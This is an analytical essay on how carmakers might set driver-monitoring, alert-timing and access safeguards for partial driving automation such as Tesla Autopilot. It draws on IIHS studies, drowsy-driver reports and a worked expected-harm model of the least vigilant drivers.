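# Designing driver-assistance safeguards for the least vigilant users

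## What driver assistance asks of the driver, and how safeguards back it up

Partial automation is driver assistance that steers a car and controls its speed together, while the driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. Examples are Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Partial automation differs from ordinary cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, and from a self-driving car, which would need no supervisor. The systems have spread quickly. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* quotes an estimate that 60% of new vehicles sold in 2025 would have one.

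A carmaker sells the same model to people who supervise it closely and to people who answer messages on the motorway, and it usually cannot tell in advance which kind of driver a buyer will be. It must still choose a set of safeguards, meaning the sensors, warnings and restrictions that keep a driver supervising. If the car waits a long time before warning a driver who has looked away, careful drivers will hardly notice the safeguard, but a careless one can travel a long way without looking at the road. With a shorter wait, the careless driver looks up sooner, but the careful one gets a warning for glancing at a child in the back seat.

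### What the driver still has to do

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classifies driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Partial automation is Level 2. According to a chart in the engineering society's magazine, SAE Update (2022), you are driving whenever a Level 2 feature is on, even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering, and you must steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires.

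The formal definition, in the vocabulary entry *level 2 driving automation*, divides the work more exactly. The system provides sustained control of the car's sideways and forward motion, and a driver "completes the object and event detection and response". "Completes" implies that the system may do some of the detecting and responding, and the driver must do the rest without knowing beforehand what the system will miss. It may brake for one stopped lorry and fail to detect the next. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual on a system that also handles city streets, lists narrow roads with oncoming cars, construction zones and complex intersections as places where the driver may have to step in. It also tells drivers never to predict whether the car will stop or continue at an intersection.

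Level 2 is a classification, not a safety standard, so a system can carry the label without any way to check that the driver is doing their share. SAE Update observed that makers more often advertise these systems as a convenience that reduces stress and relieves the monotony of driving than as a safety feature. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that rates cars, also regards them as a convenience. It finds no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer and warns that it can make it easier for attention to wander. A system that reliably holds its lane and distance might well help a driver overloaded by fog or heavy traffic, but much of the driving that people hand over is on free-flowing motorways in fair weather, where overload is seldom the problem.

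### Why supervision is hard to keep up

Handing over control of steering and speed turns the driver from an operator into a supervisor. Supervising is less work from minute to minute, but psychologists have known since the 1940s that people do it badly. Mackworth, whose research began with radar operators, found that people who watch for infrequent signals miss more of them as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90. Motorway driving with a competent assistance system meets all three conditions that make a decline more likely: the task is long, it demands little of the driver, and the events to watch for are rare.

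*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the same thing happens in cars by having people monitor the road for hazards from the driver's seat of a simulated automated vehicle. Between the start and the finish, the number of hazards that drivers spotted fell by 30%, and their reactions tended to slow. When Rice University (2019) announced a later study on the same question, Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until automation can handle every situation, and that "this research clearly shows that is not happening".

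*Mind the road*, a simulator study that recorded drivers' brain activity, found no overall effect of time or driving mode on how fast people responded in a hazard-detection task. The two did interact, however, with responses slowing slightly over time under partial automation and staying about level in manual driving. This effect is in the same direction as Greenlee's but looks much weaker, so the direction is more reliable than the 30% figure. Both results also come from simulators, where drivers are in no danger if they miss a hazard.

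If drivers become less vigilant partly because failures are rare, then making the automation fail less often also makes them less likely to catch the failures that remain. Whether the reduction in failures outweighs this effect is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems, so carmakers cannot assume that better automation needs weaker safeguards.

Even drivers who know the limits of their system find that their minds wander, because waiting for a problem is harder than driving, according to Alexandra Mueller, a research scientist who led the institute's work on rating safeguards (IIHS, 2022). No technology can determine whether someone's mind is on the road, so driver monitoring relies on outward signs such as gaze, head position and whether the hands are on the wheel.

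### One safeguard sequence, step by step

The 2020 Tesla Model 3 shows how a car acts on such signs. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, documented its Autopilot safeguards while 14 drivers new to partial automation used the cars for a month. Autopilot monitored drivers with a sensor that measured steering torque, the small turning force that a hand puts on the wheel. The car also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. When the system classified the driver's hands as off the wheel, it started a four-phase sequence.

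The warning sequence began silently. A small icon of two grey hands holding a wheel appeared at the bottom of the central touchscreen, with an instruction to turn the wheel slightly, while a blue light flashed at the top of the display. When the sequence went further, this silent phase lasted 13 seconds on average and about 15 at most. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds. The touchscreen was the only display in the cabin, so a driver looking down at a phone could easily miss the whole phase.

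Then the hands on the icon turned red, the light flashed faster and the car sounded one short tone. This phase usually lasted about 3 seconds but could last up to 10. The car then sounded two short tones, and the last phase began almost immediately. A large red-handed icon filled the centre of the display, the tone became continuous and the car slowed down. The display also showed a message that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, was unavailable for the rest of the drive. A driver who tried to switch it back on saw the same message. The longest sequence took 38 seconds from the first icon to the end.

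The driver could stop the process before the lockout by nudging the wheel or turning one of its scroll buttons. The system accepted either as proof of a hand on the wheel. The order of the phases also varied, and on three occasions the car went straight from the silent icon to slowdown and lockout. Manufacturers do not disclose the rules for such jumps.

Designers start with a soft alert because a loud one annoys people and may startle a driver into swerving or braking hard. Adding sound to the visual alert makes a driver who is looking elsewhere more likely to respond. Slowing the car makes any collision less severe and gives a driver who has merely been ignoring the tones a physical reason to take over. The lockout is for people on whom alerts alone don't work.

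Tesla has since replaced this design. Steering torque is weak evidence of attention, since a knee can supply it and a resting hand may not. According to Tesla's current manual, the cabin camera monitors whether the driver is attending to the road, and the car asks the driver to turn the wheel when the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms. Ignored warnings still escalate to a lockout for the rest of the drive. If the driver does not resume steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and pulls over. Tesla now also suspends the feature for a week after five lockouts, which it calls "strikeouts", and removes one strikeout after three and a half days if no other follows in that time.

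Such a design, old or new, consists of three things the designer can set. Monitoring covers what the car senses about the driver and what counts as inattention. Alert timing is how soon the first reminder comes and how fast later ones grow stronger. Feature access covers who may switch the system on and when the car takes it away.

A maker can do well on one of these safeguards and badly on another. In March 2024, IIHS rated 14 systems and found one acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor. General Motors' Super Cruise earned the top mark for attention reminders and emergency procedures, but it earned the bottom mark for driver monitoring, and strong alerts do little if the sensors miss the driver's lapse. Tesla's Autopilot, in a 2023 software version, rated poor for monitoring and reminders and acceptable for emergency procedures. Several makers have since changed their software, so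 the ratings describe the versions tested, not those on sale today. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the institute's president, David Harkey, took some comfort that at least one system did well in each category, which meant that the fixes already existed.

### Four kinds of least vigilant driver

A car can detect that a driver's eyes have been off the road for several seconds, but it can't directly detect the reason, and the choice of safeguard depends heavily on that reason.

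Some drivers can supervise well but are inattentive by habit, perhaps because the phone is more interesting and nothing went wrong last time. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts that Mueller and colleagues recorded. Such drivers can respond promptly to a reminder and then go back to the phone. Early alerts help by keeping each lapse short, and so do penalties the driver will remember on the next trip, such as a lockout or suspension.

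Penalties do little against drowsiness, because drivers don't consider the risk of a week's suspension as they fall asleep. *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds* (Walford, 2026) reports a National Sleep Foundation estimate that 145 million American adults have driven while impaired by sleepiness, nearly 35 million of them at least once a month. Many of these people must be careful drivers on other days, so a clean record is a poor guide to who will drive drowsy. Partial automation may add to their number, because the vigilance decrement leaves drivers vulnerable to drowsiness as well as distraction, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. A drowsy driver needs a monitor that detects the signs early, a firm prompt to stop and rest, and a car that can bring itself to a safe halt if the prompt fails.

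Tesla has been criticised for doing something close to the opposite.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US Transportation Secretary about a message that Tesla cars reportedly began to display: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". FSD is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs an alert human to watch over it. Krishnamoorthi objects to suggesting the feature to a driver whom the car has just found to be drowsy, which he distinguishes from suggesting it to an alert driver who drifts for a moment (Krishnamoorthi's office, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026). Steering assistance may make the next few minutes safer for a sleepy person who is going to drive anyway, but that is a bad reason to encourage the trip to continue. The letter also cited an NBC News count of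 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (Shepardson, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, 2026). Videos that people chose to post cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that the safeguards miss some sleeping drivers.

Other drivers try to supervise the system but cannot do it well. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video in which a 93-year-old woman uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to run errands and visit her family. Tesla promotes the system as a way for older people to keep their independence. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, argues that the slow reactions, poor sight or failing memory that make the feature attractive also make a person "a poor backup for the software". Lawyers who sue over car crashes are not neutral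 here, but his reasoning is hard to fault. University of Iowa researchers found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault in crashes at traffic signals than those aged 45 to 64, possibly because of declining vision or slower reactions. Those findings concern ordinary driving, and age is only a rough stand-in for ability. Some older drivers may also be safer with an imperfect system than with none.

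Attention reminders do almost nothing for drivers with slow reactions, who may keep both eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel, pass every sensor check and still brake too late. Earlier requests to take over would give them more time. The other remedies are to restrict access to the feature, including the roads and conditions in which the car offers it, and to advertise no more than drivers can safely use.

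Drivers who deliberately defeat the monitor pose a different problem, because every later safeguard depends on the sensor data. If the system registers the driver as attentive, it won't issue a reminder or a lockout, however well the maker has chosen the timing. Faster alerts would only bother everyone else. Some Tesla drivers told NBC News that they had evaded the cabin camera, according to Raja Krishnamoorthi's office. Cross-checking several sensors makes evasion harder, and makers can block the feature when the car has no reliable view of the driver. According to Tesla's manual, the company may permanently disable the feature on a car if the driver uses a device to get around the attention monitoring.

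## How much drivers differ in attention, and how use changes them

To decide how strict its safeguards should be, a maker needs to know how much less attentive the least vigilant drivers are than average, and whether they are the same people every week or different people on different days. The most detailed evidence comes from the month-long study in which Mueller and colleagues documented Autopilot's warning sequence.

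### Fourteen drivers and 3,858 alerts

The researchers, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had the 14 volunteers use the Teslas as their own cars. The volunteers were 25 to 58 years old, twelve of them were men, and all had an hour and a half of training first. Cameras recorded the driver, the touchscreen and the road ahead. Annotators reviewed the video frame by frame from 10 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after, noting where the driver was looking, where the driver's hands were and what else the driver was doing.

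Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended during the silent first phase, and 16 reached slowdown and lockout. The average was 276 alerts per driver, with a standard deviation of 381. When the standard deviation of a count is larger than its mean, most people are usually below the average and a few are far above it. Lockouts were even more uneven. Ten drivers had none, two had one each, one had two, and one had 12.

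Alert counts vary partly because mileage does. Someone who drives three times as far with the same habits will set off three times as many alerts, so raw counts overstate how much drivers differ in attention. The paper reports an average of 653 Autopilot miles per driver, with a standard deviation of 517. The total mileage works out to 869 per driver, which doesn't match that average, but on either figure some people drove far more than others. Drivers who had escalated alerts also tended to use Autopilot more.

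A rough calculation can estimate how much drivers differ in alerts after accounting for mileage. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.6 to 0.8 for miles and 1.4 for alerts. These ratios would be about equal if every driver set off alerts at the same rate per mile. If rates instead differ and are independent of mileage, then 1 + a² = (1 + m²)(1 + r²), where a, m and r are the ratios for alerts, miles and alerts per mile. Solving for r gives about 0.9 to 1.1, so the standard deviation of alerts per mile would be about as large as the mean. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the sample has 14 people and heavy users may behave differently.

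Alerts per mile are an imperfect measure of attention. In 52% of the first reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the torque sensor to detect. Many of these were presumably false alerts, and some of the difference in alert rates between drivers must come from how firmly they hold the wheel.

The lockouts are harder to explain away, because a driver gets one only after several seconds of tones. One driver had 12 of the 16. Even if that driver had covered a third of all the Autopilot miles, which is more than the reported spread in mileage allows, the probability of getting 12 or more by chance would be less than one in a thousand. This assumes the lockouts are independent, but no plausible correction would make this driver ordinary. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them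 within 2 seconds, so they had either missed the message or not understood it.

The study shows that a minority of drivers are very inattentive, even in a small group who know that cameras are recording them, but it cannot show how common they are. One in 14 is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 34%, and that interval assumes the volunteers were a random sample of drivers, which they were not.

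### Learning how long one can look away

The drivers' behavior also changed during the month. From week 1 to week 4, the estimated rate of first reminders (those that ended in the silent phase) rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 Autopilot miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The estimate of the increase is fairly precise (15% to 38%), but the estimate of the decrease is less so (23% to 83%) because it is based on 38 escalated alerts in the first week and nine in the last.

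Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and used it to find time to do other things. Consistent with this, drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder appeared took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both week 1 and week 4, but by week 4 they took their hands off again a second sooner after the alert ended. In the half-minute or so around each first reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving.

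A drop in escalations can therefore hide worse attention. A driver who ignores a reminder once in an hour, for 20 seconds, records one escalation. Another driver who reads a phone for most of that hour, but nudges the wheel whenever the icon appears, records dozens of first reminders and no escalations. A maker that judged its safeguards by the number of escalations would have considered the month a success.

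The 26% rise may be an underestimate. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in week 1 and 43% in week 4. Multiplying the remaining shares by the alert rates suggests that alerts to drivers with no hand on the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. These estimates are crude, because many video segments were unusable and drivers with many alerts weigh heavily in them, but they suggest that false alerts became rarer while hands-off driving became much more common.

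It is harder to say whether the drivers were less safe at the end. Crash risk grows with the length of a lapse, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could be an improvement. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them have little value. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a silent reminder and 56% of the time during it, because they turned to the touchscreen where the icon was.

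The study has no comparison group and no measure of crash risk. Its drivers were learning a new car as well as a new system. The annotators coded only the time around alerts, so how attentive the drivers were on the rest of the trip is unknown. It is also unknown whether their habits had settled by week 4. The evidence that they learned the timing is much stronger than the evidence about how this affected safety.

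### Three groups in the same Volvo

A companion study suggests that the effect of use on attention depends on who is driving, and how much. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 drivers from the Boston area, who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project without being asked, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. They counted drivers as distracted while they were handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, drinking, grooming or busy with some other object. The figures cover driving at more than 25 miles an hour on motorway-type roads.

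| Group | Distracted, driving manually: weeks 1–2, then 3–4 | Distracted, with Pilot Assist: weeks 1–2, then 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist: weeks 1–2, then 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before either update (10 drivers) | 12.1%, 16.8% | 5.7%, 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| Second, between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8%, 9.6% | 7.4%, 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| Third, after both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2%, 18.7% | 31.8%, 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

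For the first two weeks, drivers in the first two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but then their distraction more than tripled. Drivers in the third group were distracted nearly a third of the time throughout.

The right-hand column is a reason for caution about the tripling. The second group's 24.7% comes from 0.6 hours of driving among ten people, which is about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar activities. Two long meals could account for much of it. The first group doesn't add new evidence, because Reagan and colleagues had already analysed an earlier version of its data. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported from that analysis that signs of disengagement had become more than twice as likely by the end of the month.

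The third group's figures rest on nearly 26 hours with Pilot Assist and deserve more weight, though "distracted" covers some mild behaviour. Across all their driving, these nine people held a phone 9% of the time and manipulated one only 0.5% of the time. Holding a phone is a bad sign in someone supervising the system, but it isn't the same as reading one. In the second fortnight, the gap between 33.7% with Pilot Assist and 18.7% without was not statistically significant, which can easily happen with only nine drivers who differ a lot. For example, one driver, who liked to steer with a leg, accounted for 87% of the group's hands-free time with adaptive cruise control in those two weeks.

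It is hard to say why the third group was so different, because the researchers had changed several things at once. They recruited people who drove more on motorways, the software was different, and the training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas earlier sessions had emphasised its limits. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that heavy exposure to roads where the system works well may bring distraction on sooner. The training could plausibly have contributed too, but this design cannot separate the two effects.

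 Training and exposure may each have played a part.

Other research is mixed. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, found that drivers tend to shift attention away from driving when partial automation is on. They also found that new users took longer than experienced ones to complete tasks on the car's screens and instruments, so experience may shorten some distractions. But in one experiment in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people looked away from the road about 20% of the time on each of five drives, with no significant change. An older American study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, described behaviour consistent with active supervision and found no statistical link between using the features and the rate of crashes and near-crashes. Inattention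 often grows with use, but not always, and five drives may be too few for it to appear.

### Drivers asleep on camera

Volunteers driving a borrowed car full of cameras probably behave better than the public. The only evidence on the least attentive drivers is rougher, and most of it is about sleep.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC News found 13 citations against drivers in California, besides the 43 videos in the congressional letter. One owner told NBC News that he chooses to sleep while the system drives, explaining that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

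Ontario Provincial Police charged a driver whom they found asleep on Highway 417 in Ottawa on 11 November 2026, according to Beauchemin (2026) in *Driver charged after falling asleep at the wheel in self-driving car*. Global News' *Tesla driver found asleep on Highway 417 during Ottawa rush hour* reports that the car was a Tesla in rush-hour traffic and that the charge was careless driving. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, adds that the driver's eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel, and that Canadian police caught others during the year.

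The longer a video shows a driver asleep, the more strongly it suggests that the safeguards failed. A working safeguard might not have acted yet after ten seconds, but it would have acted within ten minutes. The strength of the evidence also depends on which system was on, and that is often unknown. Carscoops, a car-news site, noted that it was unknown in the case of one driver asleep in a Model X.

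The videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep. Krishnamoorthi's office mentions a federal investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which would make one video for every 74,000 cars. That ratio means very little because most sleeping drivers are not filmed, and Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes owners who break the law on camera and post the result for clout. The 43 videos may also include drivers who were awake, since Popa describes the people in them as asleep "or otherwise distracted".

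The videos also don't establish a trend. Seventeen of the 43 date from 2026, but that could reflect more sleeping, more cars with the feature, more posting or a more thorough search for recent clips. Comparing them with ordinary cars is also hard, because a person who falls asleep without steering assistance soon leaves the lane and is unlikely to be filmed before then.

Citations miss cases for a different reason. In Guessing Headlights' *An Uber Passenger Filmed His Driver Apparently Asleep at the Wheel*, a passenger in California says the sheriff's department refused his footage because deputies had to see the sleeping driver themselves. A usable rate would require a representative sample of hours driven with the system on and a count of those in which the driver was asleep.

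### Larger samples

Larger collections of real driving exist, but most do not measure attention. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance in 99 car models. The clips include video of the road and records of steering, braking and speed, but no video of the driver, so researchers cannot use them to rank the drivers by how much they watch the road. Many of the recordings also come from enthusiasts who installed openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and contributed their drives.

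Wang and Zhou cite a good reason to look at whole distributions. Eriksson and Stanton found that, when nothing was urgent, drivers took anywhere from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, with a long tail of slow responses, and argued that researchers should report the full range. An average would hide the slow drivers, who matter most for these safeguards, though some of them may simply have seen no need to hurry.

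*Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* drew on 47 vehicles and found that people used partial automation mostly on motorways, as its makers intend. The MIT project that supplied the Tesla data is larger, with 122 participants and 511,000 miles by Wang and Zhou's count, and it records drivers on camera. Its data could probably show how attention is distributed across drivers, but no such distribution seems to have been published yet for a sample of that size.

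### Whether the same drivers stay least vigilant

A car could identify the least vigilant drivers if they are the same people each week, but last week's record will be a poor guide to today if the group changes with sleep, workload and mood.

Mueller and colleagues do not publish weekly figures for each driver, and their statistical model cannot show whether the order of drivers changes. The model gives each driver a personal baseline but applies the same weekly change to all of them, so it assumes that the order stays fixed.

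There were nine lockouts in week 1, then four, two and one. Since the other three drivers had only four between them, the driver with 12 must have had at least five in the first week and at least three after it. So this driver was inattentive on more than one day. The inattention also seems to have lessened, perhaps because the driver learned from the lockouts. But anyone singled out for an extreme first week will tend to look less extreme later, whether or not they have learned anything.

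A proper test would rank drivers by reminders per mile in one week and check how well that ranking predicts the next week's. First reminders are frequent enough for this. The average driver had about 69 a week, so random variation would shift a typical count by about 12%, or somewhat more if reminders come in clusters. Escalated alerts are too rare, at little more than one per driver per week, so a ranking based on them would be mostly noise. The test would also need to separate false alerts from real lapses, because otherwise it might only show that drivers who hold the wheel lightly one week also do so the next.

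## Choosing which driver to design for

In the month-long Tesla study, one of the fourteen drivers had three-quarters of the lockouts. A carmaker has to decide how much such a driver should influence the safeguards in everyone else's car. It could design for the average driver, a chosen percentile of drivers, the worst driver, or the lowest total harm, and these rules can lead to very different designs.

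In a hypothetical fleet, a hundred drivers each use partial automation for an hour. Ninety have one long lapse of attention, and the other ten have 20 each.

### Four design rules

The drivers in this fleet average 2.9 lapses an hour, but none of them has that rate. Safeguards tuned to it would be stricter than ninety of them need and too weak for the other ten. Companies may still rely on averages because they already have them. In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting an application for European approval, Tesla counted 513 million lane changes that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) made in North America in late 2025. In only 2.5% of them had the car warned the driver about inattention in the preceding seven seconds. Tesla interprets this as high attentiveness and uses it to support a request that the car be allowed to start manoeuvres whatever the monitor has detected about the driver. But 2.5%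 is about 13 million lane changes in two months. If most of those happened with a small group of drivers, the exemption would matter most for the people least fit to have it, and an average can't show whether that is so.

Designing for a percentile is normal in ergonomics. A car seat typically adjusts to fit everyone from a woman at the 5th percentile of height to a man at the 95th, and a test laboratory can check the result. The method works less well for attention. If we rank the invented fleet from most to least attentive, the 90th driver has one lapse an hour and the 91st has 20, so a tiny change in the cut-off changes the whole design. The drivers beyond the cut-off also do the most damage, some of it to other people, whereas a man too tall for a car seat bears the discomfort himself. A 90th-percentile cut-off would have left out the Tesla driver with 12 lockouts.

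The worst-case rule sets the safeguards for the least vigilant person who might use the car. Taken literally, that person is asleep and has fitted a device to defeat the monitor, and no partial automation is safe for them. To be usable, the rule needs a limit, and the natural one is foreseeable misuse, meaning improper use that a maker could reasonably expect. This is also where legal duties tend to begin.

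Finally, a designer could add up the harm that all drivers would cause under each possible set of safeguards and choose the set with the smallest total. This expected-harm rule doesn't favour careful or careless drivers in advance, but it needs numbers that the other rules don't.

### Adding up the harm

The total is

H = Σ (mᵢ × lᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ)

where, for each driver i, m is the miles driven with the feature on, l is the number of lapses per mile, p is the chance that a lapse meets a hazard the driver then fails to deal with, and s is the severity of what follows. Different safeguards act on different factors. Restricting access reduces m. Reminders reduce l if they deter lapses and p if they cut them short, while slowing the car reduces s.

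A carmaker can estimate from its own cars how many miles people drive and how often their attention lapses. The chance that a lapse ends in a crash is much harder to estimate, partly because crash records don't reliably show what the driver was doing. IIHS found in August 2026 that police reports usually don't mention that a driver was talking, texting or fiddling with a phone.

Suppose for now that everyone in the invented fleet drives at the same speed and that all lapses are equally dangerous. Harm is then proportional to the number of lapses. The ninety careful drivers have 90 lapses between them and the other ten have 200, so a tenth of the drivers cause 69% of the harm. Halving the careful drivers' lapses would prevent 45. A measure aimed at the other ten would prevent more if it cut their lapses by more than 22.5%.

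That is an easy target only if the ten respond. If the maker introduces earlier reminders that halve the lapses of the ninety, but the ten ignore them, the total falls from 290 to 245, a drop of 16%, and the ten account for 82% of what remains. Even reminders that stopped every lapse among the ninety would reduce the total by only 31%. To go further, the maker needs something that works without the driver's cooperation, such as slowing the car. IIHS wants a slowdown to begin within 35 seconds because, as it said when it published its first ratings, drivers who ignore alerts for that long "are either in distress or misusing the system".

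A lockout also works without the driver's cooperation, but it may achieve less than it appears to. The ten would still have lapses when steering for themselves, and those lapses may be more dangerous because nothing holds the car in its lane. If a manual lapse is twice as dangerous as one with the system on, locking out the ten prevents more harm than halving the lapses of the ninety only if the ten have fewer than about eight lapses an hour in manual driving. The heavy users in the Volvo study were distracted roughly half as often without the system as with it. At that ratio, the ten would have ten manual lapses an hour, and the lockout would not reduce harm while it was in force. It would help only if it made them more careful next time. The assumption that manual lapses are twice as dangerous is a guess, but a maker that relies on lockouts should have its own estimate.

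Lapses also differ in length, and the danger probably rises faster than the length does. A hazard that appears while the driver is looking away does harm only if the driver is still looking away when the time to react runs out. Suppose the driver has three seconds to notice a hazard. During a four-second lapse, the hazard does harm only if it appears in the first second. During a 12-second lapse, it does harm if it appears at any point in the first nine seconds, so a lapse three times as long carries nine times the risk.

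Hazards differ in how much time they leave a driver to react. If those times are spread evenly from zero to longer than the longest lapse, the risk from a lapse grows with the square of its length. Suppose the ninety drivers have lapses of four seconds and the ten have lapses of eight. Each longer lapse then counts four times as much, and the ten drivers cause 800 of the 890 units of harm, or 90%. A measure that cuts the harm from the ten by more than about 5.6% does more good than halving the number of lapses among the ninety. A reminder that made the ten look up after six seconds would remove 350 units without reducing the number of lapses.

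By the same reasoning, splitting one long lapse into two equal ones halves the total harm, provided that between them the driver takes in what is happening on the road.

### When many careful drivers outweigh a few careless ones

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, gave the best-known argument against focusing on the worst cases. In the 1980s he pointed out that doctors who treat only high-risk patients may miss most cases of a disease, because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, the risk of Down's syndrome was about 20 times higher for mothers aged 40 and over than for mothers under 30, but the younger women had 78 times as many births. As a result, the younger women had about half of the affected babies and the older women had 13%.

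The ten careless drivers in the invented fleet also have 20 times the risk of the others. Rose's argument fails for them because the careful drivers outnumber them by only nine to one. In general, the low-risk group causes more of the harm when it outnumbers the high-risk group by more than the ratio of their risks, which here is 20 to one.

In the Tesla study, the answer depends on the kind of lapse. One driver had 12 lockouts, while the other thirteen shared four, or about 0.3 each. The first driver's risk was 39 times the others' average, but there were only 13 times as many of them, so Rose's argument fails for lockouts. Alerts of all kinds were spread more evenly. Their mean and standard deviation imply that no single driver set off more than about 43% of them, so any thirteen drivers set off more than half. For everyday lapses, Rose may well be right that the ordinary driver matters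 more than the extreme one. Which kind of lapse does more damage overall depends on how steeply risk rises with the length of a lapse, and nobody has measured that for these drivers.

Rose thought doctors could both help high-risk individuals and lower the risk of a whole population. *Sick individuals and sick populations*, a review published two decades later, also concluded that public health needs both. The two are easier to combine in cars. A doctor who prescribes a drug to everybody gives the healthy the same dose as the sick. But a reminder that sounds whenever a driver has looked away for too long would sound 200 times for the ten and 90 times for the ninety, under the same rule and without anyone having to identify the ten. This is a strong argument for a strict uniform threshold if the sensors are accurate. With poor sensors, careful drivers get reminders they did nothing to cause.

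Rose also warned that when a measure reaches everyone, each person gains so little that a small side effect can cancel the gain. Those false alerts could be such a side effect. Halving the lapses of the ninety careful drivers saves each of them half a lapse an hour. If the extra reminders make them look at the screen often enough to add the equivalent of half a lapse an hour, they are no safer than before.

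### The case for designing to the worst driver, and the case against

A buyer accepts some danger in return for an easier drive, but pedestrians bear the risk without agreeing to it or benefiting from it. In a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), two former Tesla employees who had labelled video to train Full Self-Driving (Supervised) recalled clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the system had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos. If the accounts are accurate, those pedestrians were safe because the driver was watching, and a driver with 20 long lapses an hour might not have been.

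The expected-harm rule gives an injury to a pedestrian the same weight as an injury to the driver. Someone who thinks it matters that the pedestrian didn't consent to the risk will want to give the pedestrian's injury more weight, and that moves the design towards the worst case.

A carmaker also can't choose its buyers, whereas a haulage company can interview its drivers, train them and dismiss the careless ones. A buyer may lend the car to a teenage son or sell it to a stranger. The maker can withdraw the feature later, but only after the driver has shown signs of carelessness, and the first sign may be a crash.

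Designers cannot rely on careless drivers to ask for stricter settings, since those drivers may not think they need them. In an IIHS survey, regular users of three systems said they were more likely to eat, text or do similar things with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022). David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that early adopters "still have a poor understanding of the technology's limits", as quoted in CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. This shows drivers misjudging the car rather than themselves, but drivers who think the car needs little watching have no reason to suspect that they watch it too little.

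Drivers who supervise properly, however, can fairly complain that they put up with reminders, restrictions and a camera pointed at their faces because of what other people do. Most countries let people buy cars that can go well above the speed limit, and they punish those who speed. They could treat partial automation the same way, since the driver holds a licence, has read the warnings and has agreed to supervise.

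Drivers are responsible for how they drive, but that doesn't settle how the safeguards should be designed. A court can hold a driver fully to blame for a crash that a better reminder would have prevented, and the victim is no better off. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that "blaming drivers will not stop the next crash", and thinks better driver monitoring might help a good deal. What carmakers tell drivers can also weaken the argument that drivers are responsible. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk said that Tesla would look at the safety statistics and, within a month or two, "allow you to text and drive, essentially". Six months later Tesla had not done so, and the fine print on its website still required active supervision.

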